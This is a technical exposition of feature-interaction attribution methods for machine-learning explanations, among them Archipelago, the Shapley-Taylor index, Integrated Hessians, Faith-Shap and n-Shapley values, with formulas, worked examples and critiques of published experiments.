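Archipelago divides the features of an input into groups that don't overlap and gives each group one score. By contrast, the original form of Integrated Hessians scores pairs of features, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives a separate score to every set of features up to a chosen size. Tsang and colleagues at the University of Southern California released Archipelago in June 2020 and published it at a machine-learning conference later that year. They named it Archipelago because they picture the groups as islands.

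Archipelago finds the groups with ArchDetect and scores them with ArchAttribute. Both use only the model's outputs on masked inputs, so they work with any model, and ReLU networks need no smoothing.

### ArchDetect: two contexts for each pair

Two features can interact in one context and not in another, so a thorough test of a pair would average over all contexts. With 40 features, each pair has $2^{38}$ of them, about 275 billion. ArchDetect uses two, one with all the other features present and one with all of them masked. It squares the pair's discrete derivative in each context and averages the results:

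$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\frac12\left[\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}F(N\setminus\{i,j\})}{h_ih_j}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}F(\emptyset)}{h_ih_j}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the distance between feature $i$'s actual value and its baseline value. Tsang and colleagues set it to 1 for text and images. For a table of measurements, using the actual distance makes a pair's strength depend on the units. Recording a weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies $h_i$ by 1,000 and divides the strength of every pair containing that feature by a million, although the model's outputs stay the same. The examples below use $h_i=1$.

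Squaring stops effects of opposite sign from cancelling. In the majority function of three features, each pair's derivatives of 1 and $-1$ cancel in the Shapley interaction index, but ArchDetect gives the pair a strength of 1. But squaring also hides whether the features complement each other or are redundant.

The context with everything present is useful for detecting interactions that depend on combinations of actual feature values. For example, if a classifier recognises a cat only when the ears, nose and fur are all visible, any two of these interact while the third is present. The context with everything masked matches how ArchAttribute later scores the groups.

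Model B from the earlier sections, $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3$, gives these strengths:

| Pair | Derivative, third feature masked | Derivative, third feature present | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |

### From pairs to groups

ArchDetect ranks the pairs by strength, keeps the top few and merges any that share a feature. For example, if it keeps the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), it merges them into one group of features 1, 2 and 3. Each feature that is in none of the chosen pairs becomes its own group.

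The merging relies on the definition of an interaction, under which every pair of features within an interacting set also interacts. A detector that finds all the interacting pairs can therefore recover larger interactions without searching for them. But merging can also group features that do not all interact jointly. The model $x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ has no three-way interaction, yet ArchDetect merges its two pairs because they share $x_2$. A group of five words therefore does not imply a five-way interaction.

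In a real network, almost every pair probably interacts a little. Keeping them all would merge the whole input into one group, whose score would be the total change in output. Tsang and colleagues therefore keep only the top three pairs for sentences and the top five for images. This also limits group size, since three overlapping pairs can connect at most four words and five can connect at most six parts of an image.

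The number of pairs can change how a user interprets the explanation. Tsang and colleagues built a display with a slider that sets this number and tried it on a positive review that called a film predictable but praised its style. With no pairs, "predictable" and "but" both appeared as negative. As the slider moved up, they joined a group with "jumps", "with" and "style", and the group was positive. Both displays are correct, because the first colours each word by its own effect and the second by the effect of the group. But two users who each saw only one display could draw opposite conclusions about the effect of "predictable".

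### ArchAttribute: the effect of a group alone

A group's score is the model's output with only that group present, minus the output with everything masked:

$$\phi(I)=F(I)-F(\emptyset)$$

This score is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all the sets inside the group, so it includes the members' main effects as well as their interactions. For a single feature, it equals the main effect that the Shapley-Taylor index gives at order 2, so it depends just as heavily on the model's output for an almost empty input.

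Tsang and colleagues explain the choice using the phrase "not very bad". To score "very bad" by itself, they replace "not" with a blank token, because "not" would interact with the other two words. The score then describes "very bad" in general rather than its role in this phrase. If ArchDetect fails to connect "not" to the group, the explanation will show "very bad" as strongly negative, even though the full phrase is only mildly critical.

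### Why the scores sum to the output

The scores satisfy completeness if the groups are right, meaning that no interaction crosses from one group to another. In that case the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, plus a constant:

$$f(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_{I_i})+b$$

When only group $i$ is present, every other function has its baseline value. Subtracting the output at the baseline removes those values and the constant, which leaves

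$$\phi(I_i)=g_i(\text{input})-g_i(\text{baseline})$$

Adding this up over all the groups gives the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

If the groups are wrong, the sum of the scores differs from the total by the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets that span more than one group. In model B, keeping only the strongest pair gives the groups $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1\}$. Their scores are $2+4+1=7$ and 1, which sum to 8, while the output is 11. The missing 3 is the three-way interaction. Keeping one more pair merges all three features into a single group with a score of 11, which is complete but gives only the total change in output.

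Whoever keeps only the top few pairs should therefore expect a gap. A second measurement can show which groups cause it. Tsang and colleagues prove that completeness also holds, under the same condition, for a method they call Difference, which removes a group from the full input and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_d(I)=F(N)-F(N\setminus I)$$

ArchAttribute and Difference give a group the same score if it doesn't interact with the rest of the input. For the group $\{2,3\}$ in model B, ArchAttribute gives 7 and Difference gives $11-1=10$. The gap of 3 is the net interaction between the group and feature 1. Comparing the two scores takes little compute and can show that a group interacts with other features, although interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

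### The Set Attribution axiom

Tsang and colleagues propose an axiom called Set Attribution for scoring groups of features. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups, and each function is zero for some values of its features, then each group's score should equal the value of its function. For $x_1x_2+x_3$, features 1 and 2 together should get $x_1x_2$, and feature 3 should get $x_3$. ArchAttribute satisfies the axiom if each function is zero at the baseline.

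Pair scores from the Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians do not satisfy this axiom. For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, the axiom requires a score of 3 for the two features together. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair 1 and each feature 1. Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0.5 in total and each feature 1.25.

In both cases the scores inside the group sum to 3. This holds whenever the groups are right, because both methods are linear and complete. Tsang and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients can also satisfy the axiom if its scores are summed within each group. The axiom rules out reading a pair's interaction score as the pair's whole effect, but neither rival method's score is meant to be read that way.

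The counterexample that Tsang and colleagues use against these methods has two errors. The function is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$$

where feature 2 interacts with nothing. They state that Integrated Hessians always gives feature 2 a score of zero, because the method is based on second derivatives. This overlooks the first-order term in the diagonal entries. By the self completeness property of Janizek and colleagues, feature 2 keeps its full Integrated Gradients score. With a baseline of 0 and $x_2=2$, that score is 2, which is the feature's entire effect. Only its scores with other features are zero.

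The second error is applying the axiom to a function it doesn't cover. The axiom requires each group's function to reach zero somewhere, but they assign $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1$ to feature 2, and this expression is never below 1. ArchAttribute also fails the example, since it gives feature 2 a score of 2, while the axiom as they apply it requires 3. Their conclusion about the rival methods is still correct, as the simpler function above shows.

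### What should the score of "bad" and "awful" be?

Archipelago and the two earlier methods differ most visibly in how they score words with similar meanings. Tsang and colleagues used all three to explain how BERT, a pre-trained language model that they had trained further to classify film reviews, classified "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". The Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians gave positive scores to pairs such as "bad" and "awful", while ArchAttribute gave them negative scores.

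Both can be right. For example, suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 1 on their own, but together lower it by 1.2.

| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Both | Discrete derivative | ArchAttribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" and "awful" | −1 | −1 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Two words that simply add up | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| "not" and "bad" | −0.5 | −2 | +1 | +3.5 | +1 |

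The discrete derivative is positive for "bad" and "awful" because the two words are partly redundant, like the repeated adjectives earlier. ArchAttribute instead measures their joint effect, which is negative because they make the review more negative.

Tsang and colleagues object that a positive score for two insults is impossible to interpret. They argue that earlier methods do not separate how strongly features interact from what the features contribute. The objection is reasonable for visual displays, because someone who sees "bad" and "awful" joined by a line in the colour for praise may wrongly conclude that the model misclassified the sentence.

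However, the comparison that prompted the complaint showed the pair scores without the main effects. A full Shapley-Taylor explanation of the made-up example has three scores, $-1$, $-1$ and $+0.8$, which sum to the same $-1.2$. It also distinguishes partly redundant words from independent ones, whereas ArchAttribute gives both cases the same score in the first two rows of the table. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed their index to separate the influence features have together from the influence they have independently.

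Archipelago uses non-additivity only to decide which features belong together. In their 2021 survey, Tsang and colleagues divide research on interactions into detecting which features interact and understanding how. By that description, ArchAttribute only partly accomplishes the second task, because its score doesn't show whether a group's members reinforce, repeat or reverse each other's effects.

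ArchAttribute's score is better than ArchDetect's for showing readers what a phrase did to the prediction, but it is the wrong score for studying how the model combines words. There is little reason to choose between them, since ArchDetect already runs the model with both words, with each one alone and with neither. Those four outputs are enough to calculate both scores for a pair, including the sign of the interaction, which ArchDetect discards by squaring.

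### Interactions that both contexts miss

ArchDetect never looks at a pair while some of the other features are present and some are masked. An interaction that appears only in such contexts is invisible to it. One example is

$$x_1x_2x_3(1-x_4)(1-x_5)(1-x_6)$$

which equals 1 when the first three features are present and the last three are masked, and 0 otherwise. Features 1 and 2 interact only if feature 3 is present and features 4, 5 and 6 are masked. Features 1 and 4 interact only if 2 and 3 are present and 5 and 6 are masked. Each of the 15 pairs interacts in exactly one of its 16 contexts, and that context is always a mixed one. ArchDetect gives all 15 pairs a strength of zero.

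ArchDetect misses a product of this kind completely only if the product requires at least three features to be present and at least three to be masked. Smaller products can still lead to the wrong groups. For $x_1x_2(1-x_3)(1-x_4)$, ArchDetect finds the pair 1, 2 when everything else is masked and the pair 3, 4 when everything else is present. It finds no interaction between the two pairs, so it returns two groups instead of one.

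Tsang and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of actual values and baseline values. They argue that a blank token has no meaning, so there is no reason to expect a model to respond in a special way to "bad", "terrible", a blank and "horrible". Combinations of actual words, such as "bad", "terrible" and "horrible", make more sense as interactions.

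That argument works fairly well for the six-way product, which treats masked features as a signal. The product is also zero both at the input and at the baseline, so missing it does not affect completeness. But an ordinary neural network unit can be just as invisible:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4-2)$$

Its output is 0 with up to two features present, 1 with three and 2 with all four. A pair's discrete derivative is $0-0-0+0=0$ if the other two features are masked and $2-1-1+0=0$ if both are present. It is $1-0-0+0=1$ only if exactly one of them is present, a case ArchDetect doesn't check. ArchDetect therefore finds no interactions and puts each feature in its own group, and ArchAttribute gives every group a score of 0. These scores sum to 0, although the output rises by 2 when all four features go from masked to present.

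A blank has no special meaning for this unit. The unit starts to respond when more than two features are present, and ArchDetect tests it only well below and well above that point. A model that becomes confident after a certain number of positive words would behave similarly. ArchDetect misses the interactions in the majority function of five features for the same reason. A reviewer of the paper by Tsang and colleagues raised a related example, a function that equals 1 only when exactly half of ten features are positive.

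Tsang and colleagues tested their assumption by adding more contexts. They ranked the pairs using one context, then two, and so on up to ten, and measured how many of the top five or ten pairs stayed the same at each step. They ran this test on BERT with film reviews and on ResNet152, an image classifier, with 100 photographs. The top pairs changed a great deal when they started with the context in which everything is present and added the one in which everything is masked. They drew the third and later contexts at random, and the rankings quickly became stable as they added these.

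They take this as support for using only two contexts. The large change at the second step shows that the two contexts find different pairs, so using both is better than using either alone. The later stability is weaker evidence, because each new context makes up a smaller share of the average (a third at the third step, a tenth at the tenth). The ranking would therefore tend to settle even if mixed contexts contained important interactions. A stronger test would compare ArchDetect's top pairs with those from many random contexts.

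### Detection on four synthetic functions

To test detection where the answer is known, Tsang and colleagues wrote four functions of 40 features. Every feature is 1 in the input and $-1$ at the baseline, and every function includes the plain sum of all 40 features. The functions differ in their interactions:

- $F_1$ has products of pairs.
- $F_2$ has two rules that each equal 1 if 20 particular features are all present and $-1$ otherwise. The rules share ten features.
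- $F_3$ is like $F_2$, but the first rule requires its 20 features to be masked.
- $F_4$ has one rule that requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be masked, and another that requires 20 features to be present.

Each method ranked all 780 pairs, and the table gives the AUC of each ranking, where 0.5 is again chance.

| Method | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_3$ | $F_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
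| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Integrated Hessians also scored 1.0 on $F_1$, but it doesn't work on the other three functions because they jump between values and have no useful derivatives.

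The last three functions exactly fit ArchDetect's two contexts, as Tsang and colleagues acknowledge in describing them as suited to those contexts. ArchDetect can detect a rule that needs 20 features present when all other features are present, and one that needs 20 features masked when all others are masked. The mixed rule in $F_4$ has only three features, the most a mixed rule can have if the two contexts are always to reveal all its pairs. If the six-way product replaced it, ArchDetect would miss all 15 of the product's pairs. The perfect scores confirm that ArchDetect detects interactions that appear in its two contexts, but they don't measure how often real models contain interactions that don't.

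The near-chance scores of the two Shapley methods need a different explanation, because both indices detect these interactions when computed exactly. On $F_2$, the exact Shapley-Taylor index divides each rule's rise of 2 equally among its 190 pairs, so an interacting pair gets at least $2/190\approx0.011$ and every other pair gets zero. It would therefore have ranked the pairs perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. The exact Shapley interaction index, which gives an interacting pair at least $2/19$, would have done so too.

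Sampling missed most of the interacting pairs. An exact calculation of the Shapley-Taylor index on 40 features needs the output for about a trillion masked inputs, so anyone using it has to sample orderings of the features instead. For a rule like those in $F_2$, each ordering gives a score to only one pair, the last two of the rule's features to be added, as in the uniqueness proof for the index. After 20 orderings, about 90% of a rule's 190 pairs still score zero, which ties them with the pairs that don't interact. The expected AUC is therefore about 0.55, which matches the published value.

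The same explanation fits the score of 0.78 on $F_3$. A rule that needs 20 features masked stops holding as soon as the first of them is unmasked, and all 19 pairs that include that feature get credit. Twenty orderings find most of this rule's pairs but only a tenth of the other rule's, which gives an expected AUC of about 0.77. In the preprint, Tsang and colleagues reported 0.50, 0.53 and 0.51 for the index on the same three functions, which are the values expected from a single ordering.

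Finding nine tenths of a rule's pairs on $F_2$ would take roughly 440 orderings. The experiment is good evidence that ArchDetect finds large all-or-nothing rules with far less computation than sampling does, but it is no evidence that the Shapley-Taylor index measures the wrong thing.

Neural Interaction Detection and ANOVA were also at a disadvantage because they learn from examples. If each feature is equally likely to be present or masked, a rule that needs 20 particular features present holds in about one example in a million, so a training set would almost never contain such an example.

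### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchAttribute separately, on phrases and parts of images that people had labelled. They did not use ArchDetect in this test because the annotators had already chosen the groups.

The text test used film reviews in which people had rated the sentiment of each phrase on a five-point scale, and measured the correlation between these ratings and each method's scores for BERT. The image test used photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. An outlined part counted as relevant if its name matched the class that ResNet152 predicted, and the AUC measured how well the scores separated relevant parts from the rest. The baseline was a blank token for each word in the text test and a black image in the image test.

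| Method | Single words, correlation | Phrases, correlation | Image parts, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.745 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling Occlusion | 0.670 | 0.794 | n/a |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.473 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Difference | 0.333 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.657 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | n/a | 0.128 | n/a |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.160 | −0.018 | 0.530 |

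The large gap between ArchAttribute and the three interaction indices mostly reflects what each one measures. People rated how positive or negative a phrase was as a whole, which is the quantity that ArchAttribute estimates. An interaction index should give a positive score to "bad" and "awful" and a score of zero to two words whose effects add up, so even a perfect index would correlate poorly with the ratings. The indices also ran only on pairs, because larger sets took too much computation.

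Adding the main effects would have made the comparison fairer. For a two-word phrase, the Shapley-Taylor pair score plus the two main effects equals ArchAttribute's score plus some shares of larger interactions. The two methods should have tied in the single-word column, because at order 2 the Shapley-Taylor score of a single word is identical to ArchAttribute's. The 0.657 presumably comes from order 1, where the scores are ordinary Shapley values.

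Comparisons with methods that also score a phrase as a whole are more informative. Sampling Occlusion, which works only on consecutive words in text models, came within 0.042 of ArchAttribute's correlation on phrases. Difference uses the same groups as ArchAttribute and would give identical scores if the phrases didn't interact with the rest of the sentence. Its correlation was 0.197 lower, so they evidently do interact. Unsurprisingly, a phrase's effect by itself is closer to what people think the phrase means than its effect on the full sentence is. But the effect on the full sentence may matter more to someone who wants to know why the model classified that sentence as it did.

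The table covers only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. Leaving out the ambiguous middle makes high correlations easier to reach, and the methods were tested on different phrases because each method's own scores determined the selection. Tsang and colleagues report similar results with other cut-offs. For the single-word test in the preprint, they compared the word scores with the weights of a simple linear model, and a reviewer questioned why those weights should serve as a reference. The published version uses human ratings instead. ArchAttribute scores highest in both versions.

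All of these results measure how plausible the explanations are to people, but the model may have relied on something that people would not. Mehrotra and colleagues, who developed a competing method, tested faithfulness in 2026 by replacing the parts of an image that each method scored highest and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy fell. A higher number means a steeper fall. On photographs of varied objects and animals, Archipelago beat Integrated Gradients on three of four networks, for example with 0.24 against 0.06 on MobileNet. On photographs of birds, it lost on all four, with 0.06 against 0.61 on VGG, possibly because it gives a whole segment of an image the same score, while bird species often differ in small details.

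### Sentences, X-rays and advertisements

The complete method, with ArchDetect's own groups, appears only in examples. In "I regret to report that these ops are just not extreme enough", it grouped "regret", "not", "extreme" and "enough" and gave them a strongly negative score. In another review, it connected the start of "lousy" to the "un" of a word much later in the sentence. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so some interactions are between parts of a single word, such as "thought-provoking". These interactions are real, but they reveal more about how the model processes text than about how it combines ideas.

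Tsang and colleagues also explained a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In randomly selected images that it classified as positive, the groups with positive scores tended to include the large blood vessels near the heart. COVID-19 mainly affects the lungs, so the classifier may have relied on something unrelated to the disease. Tsang and colleagues did not investigate this pattern.

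The last example is a model that predicts whether a user will click on an online advertisement. Archipelago grouped the user's device with the position of the banner and gave the group a positive score, which means that this device and this position together raise the prediction above its baseline. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses the banner's position according to the device, but the position is one of the model's inputs, not its output. The score also doesn't show whether the position matters more for this device than for others. Measuring that would require the discrete derivative.

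## 2022 to 2026: which scores separate interactions from single effects

ArchAttribute gives a group of features one score that combines their single effects with their interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians report the two separately, but their values differ. For example, in the product $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, neither feature has any effect alone. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature a main effect of 0, while Integrated Hessians gives each a main effect equal to a quarter of the output.

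Those quarters are an example of leakage, in which part of an interaction appears in the scores of single features. Between 2022 and 2026, theorists compared the methods by working out which scores each one assigns a pure interaction to. A method can avoid leakage from an interaction between two features by assigning it to the pair. Leakage is harder to avoid when three features interact, because an explanation that stops at pairs has no score for that interaction.

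### Faith-Shap: the best fit to masked outputs

Tsai and colleagues choose the scores whose sums best predict the model's outputs for masked inputs. For an explanation of order $k$, their index Faith-Shap is the solution of a weighted regression:

$$\min_{e}\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Big(F(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\,|T|\le k}e_T\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Here $e_T$ is the score of the set $T$. The weight $\mu$ is infinite for the full input and for the fully masked one, so the scores must reproduce those two outputs exactly, which gives completeness.

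Faith-Shap keeps linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and completeness. It drops the recursive axiom of the Shapley interaction index and the interaction distribution axiom of the Shapley-Taylor index. Instead, Tsai and colleagues require the scores to solve a regression of this kind for some choice of weights. They prove that only the weights above give scores that satisfy the other four axioms. At order 1, the scores are the ordinary Shapley values. A related index, Faith-Banzhaf, weights all masked inputs equally and does not satisfy completeness.

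The cross-term model $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$ is small enough to solve by hand at order 2. By symmetry, every feature gets the same score $u$ and every pair the same score $w$. An exact fit to the full input requires $3u+3w=3+c$. With one feature present the model outputs 1 and the scores predict $u$. With two present, the model outputs 2 and the scores predict $2u+w$. Both sizes have equal weight, so the regression minimises

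$$(1-u)^2+(2-2u-w)^2$$

which gives $u=1-c/6$ and $w=c/2$. The predictions are then off by $c/6$ in opposite directions. The Shapley-Taylor scores fit single features perfectly but miss by $c/3$ when two are present, and their total squared error is twice as large.

These are also the main effects of SHAP interaction values. They turn negative when $c$ exceeds 6, even though each feature raises the output in every context. So the best fit to the masked outputs can still give a single effect the wrong sign.

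Tsai and colleagues also give a closed form for every order. At order 2, with $t$ for the size of $T$, it simplifies to

$$e_{ij}=a(\{i,j\})+\sum_{T\supset\{i,j\}}\frac{6}{t(t+1)}\,a(T),\qquad e_i=a(\{i\})-\sum_{T\ni i,\;t>2}\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}\,a(T)$$

Setting $t=3$ gives the $1/2$ and $-1/6$ found above. Every interaction too large to get its own score therefore changes the main effects, which violates the interaction distribution axiom.

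Three models of three features show what each choice costs:

| Model | Shapley-Taylor, single | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Faith-Shap, single | Faith-Shap, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

Faith-Shap gives different scores to a majority vote and a product, which the Shapley-Taylor index scores the same. But Faith-Shap gives a majority vote the same scores as an average, which has no interactions.

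### Which contexts count

Faith-Shap does better on the eleven-person project from the Shapley-Taylor section. With a friction of 0.1 per pair, it gives each person 0.95 and each pair $-0.091$, whereas the Shapley-Taylor index gave each person 0 and each pair $+0.1$.

The empty context, which distorted the Shapley-Taylor score, has a weight of 0.045 in Faith-Shap, compared with 0.182 in the Shapley-Taylor index. Tsai and colleagues show that a Faith-Shap pair score is an average along the diagonal of Owen's multilinear extension, weighted by $6t(1-t)$, whereas the Shapley-Taylor index uses $2(1-t)$. Here $t$ is again the probability that each feature is present. The Faith-Shap weight peaks at $t = 1/2$, so the pair scores depend most on contexts in which about half of the other features are present. For 20 features, the context with all other features masked and the context with all of them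 present each have a weight of 0.014.

This protects the scores from odd outputs on nearly empty inputs. But a sentence with half its words missing is also unlike ordinary text, and the contexts closest to the real input get little weight.

In a second example from the same paper, a family of eleven earns 3 if one member runs a wind turbine. If $x\ge2$ members do, it earns $2x-2\ln(x+1)$, so after the second member, each additional member adds more than the one before. (The printed formula adds the logarithm, but the published scores fit only if it is subtracted.) The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 3 and each pair $-0.29$, because two members earn far less than twice what one earns. Faith-Shap gives each person 1.20 and each pair $+0.07$, and this positive pair score matches the increasing gains in all the larger groups.

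Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to a BERT model that classified film reviews from their first two sentences. In a review whose writer had never forgotten the film, "never" and "forgot" were each negative alone but had an interaction of 0.818. In a complaint about a film's "only good element", "only" and "good" were each positive alone but had an interaction of $-0.375$.

### n-Shapley values and additive models

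Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended SHAP interaction values from pairs to sets of any size. Their n-Shapley values start from the Shapley interaction index $I$ and correct the smaller sets each time the order goes up:

$$\Phi^k_S=\begin{cases}I(S)&\text{if }|S|=k\\[2pt]\Phi^{k-1}_S+B_{k-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus S,\;|K|=k-|S|}I(S\cup K)&\text{if }|S|<k\end{cases}$$

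The constants $B_1=-\tfrac12$, $B_2=\tfrac16$ and so on are the Bernoulli numbers, which completeness requires. At order 2, a feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair scores, as in SHAP interaction values. In model B, $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3$, the pair score for features 2 and 3 is 2.5 at order 2 and falls to $2.5-\tfrac12\cdot3=1$, the pair's own coefficient, at order 3. When the order equals the number of features, all the scores are Möbius coefficients.

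A generalised additive model of order $k$ is a sum of functions that each use at most $k$ features. At order 1, the model can fit any curve to each feature's effect but can't combine features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that for a model of order $k$, n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap all return the same scores at order $k$, which are the values of the component functions. The methods agree because they differ only in how they divide the Möbius coefficients of sets larger than $k$, and such a model has none.

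They therefore differ only on interactions among more features than the order of explanation. The table gives the share of a pure interaction that each of its features and pairs of features receives at order 2.

| Features in the interaction | Shapley-Taylor: pair, single | n-Shapley: pair, single | Faith-Shap: pair, single |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333, 0 | 0.5, −0.167 | 0.5, −0.167 |
| 4 | 0.167, 0 | 0.333, −0.25 | 0.3, −0.2 |
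| 10 | 0.022, 0 | 0.111, −0.4 | 0.055, −0.145 |

*InstaSHAP* (2025) compares the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and n-Shapley values using similar tables of coefficients. A product of ten features has no main effects, but n-Shapley values give each feature $-0.4$ to offset pair scores that sum to 5. If two of these indices give different scores for the same prediction, the model must contain interactions among more features than the explanation can show. Equal scores are weaker evidence that such interactions are absent, because large interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

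The theorem also depends on how features are masked. It holds if the replacement values are drawn from the data independently of the remaining features. If they are drawn conditionally on the remaining features, the theorem holds only when the features are independent. For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, both features average zero, and the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is $0.5x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, conditionally masking $x_1$ while keeping $x_2$ gives an expected output of 0.5. Feature 2 then gets a main effect of 0.5 and the pair an interaction of $-0.5$, although the model doesn't use feature 2.

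Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the score for age for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's income group from the most similar people in the training data. At order 1, people of the same age got different scores because each score included interactions with that person's other features. At the full order of ten, the scores for age lay on a single curve.

They also measured the average size of the interactions in four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. Additive models without interactions were fairly accurate on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour classifier relied on much larger interactions and was often less accurate. Yet someone can explain its decision by pointing to the neighbours, so a model with large interactions is not necessarily hard to explain.

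Even a correct formula can produce single effects that don't exist if the masked outputs are estimated from too few samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with 100 to a million samples on checkerboard functions, which consist of one interaction among $k$ features. With too few samples, the scores showed spurious effects for smaller sets of features. With enough, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could also detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have required prohibitively many samples.

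### Leakage in Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians counts part of an interaction as single effects even when the interaction involves only two features. For $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 a score of $x_1x_2/2$. Because this score is also a product of both features, applying Integrated Gradients again splits it equally, so a quarter of the output goes to feature 1's own cell and a quarter to its cell with feature 2. Feature 2's row is the same. The two diagonal cells count as main effects, so half of a pure interaction appears as single effects.

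Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the general rule for products of powers. If feature $i$ has the exponent $m_i$ and all the exponents sum to $m$, Integrated Hessians gives

$$\text{feature } i:\ \frac{m_i^2}{m^2},\qquad \text{pair } i,j:\ \frac{2m_im_j}{m^2}$$

of the output, with both orders of the pair added. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ the main effect of feature 1 is 98% of the output and the pair gets 2%. A reader would conclude that feature 2 hardly matters, but masking it reduces the output to zero.

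Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose an axiom called the baseline test for interactions, which requires a pure interaction of at most $k$ features to give a score only to its own set. They reason that a feature at its baseline counts as absent, and that a set has no interaction of its own if it doesn't change the output when all other features are absent. The Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values pass this test, while Integrated Hessians and the Shapley value applied twice fail it. The interaction distribution axiom is stricter because it also prevents interactions of more than $k$ features from contributing to the scores of sets with fewer than $k$ features.

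A modified version of Integrated Hessians first calculates the pure effects of single features and pairs from masked outputs and assigns them directly. It then applies Integrated Hessians only to what is left. In model B, this changes the main effects from 1.33, 2.58 and 4.58 to 1.33, 2.33 and 4.33. These are still above the 1, 2 and 4 that the features contribute alone, because a third of the three-way interaction still leaks into them.

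Sum of Powers, their other method, removes this remainder too. A feature's main effect is its effect with everything else masked, as in the Shapley-Taylor index. For a pair at order 2, the calculation has three steps:

1. Hold feature $i$ at its actual value and treat its Integrated Gradients score as the output of a new game among the other features.
2. Compute the Shapley value of feature $j$ in that game.
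3. Repeat with $i$ and $j$ exchanged, and add the two results.

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, feature 1's Integrated Gradients score is 1/2 when feature 2 is present and 0 when it is masked, a difference of 1/2. Swapping the two features' roles gives another 1/2, so the pair gets the whole output. Holding feature $i$ fixed keeps its single effect out of the pair's score, because none of the change in feature $i$'s score can then come from feature $i$ itself.

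The price is that Sum of Powers shares the Shapley-Taylor index's reliance on almost empty inputs for its main effects.

What counts as leakage depends on the baseline. If the baseline of $x_1x_2$ is $(1,1)$ instead of zero, the function becomes

$$x_1x_2=1+(x_1-1)+(x_2-1)+(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$$

and at the input $(2,2)$ each feature has a genuine main effect of 1, with an interaction of 1. Bordt and von Luxburg prove a general version of this. Every way of masking features corresponds to exactly one way of splitting a model into single effects and interactions, and the reverse is also true.

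### The metagame: how one feature changes another's score

Baniecki and colleagues extended the idea behind Sum of Powers in 2026 to any first-order method that can score masked inputs. Let $\phi_i(S)$ be the method's score for feature $i$ when only the features in $S$ are present. The metagame for feature $i$ is a game among all the other features, in which a group $S$ earns

$$\nu_i(S)=\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})$$

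The influence of feature $j$ on feature $i$, written $\varphi_{j\to i}$, is the Shapley value of $j$ in this game. Feature $i$'s own effect $\varphi_{i\to i}$ is $\nu_i(\emptyset)$, its score when everything else is masked. By the completeness of the Shapley value, these parts sum to feature $i$'s original score:

$$\phi_i=\varphi_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\ne i}\varphi_{j\to i}$$

Their main example is $f=x_1+x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. Only feature 1 has an effect on its own. In the table, $I$ stands for the interaction $x_1x_2^2$.

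| Method | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | Effect of 2 on 1 | Effect of 1 on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value applied twice | $x_1+I/4$ | $I/4$ | $I/4$ | $I/4$ |
| Integrated Hessians | $x_1+I/9$ | $4I/9$ | $2I/9$ | $2I/9$ |
| Shapley-Taylor | $x_1$ | 0 | $I$ for the pair | $I$ for the pair |
| Sum of Powers | $x_1$ | 0 | $I$ for the pair | $I$ for the pair |
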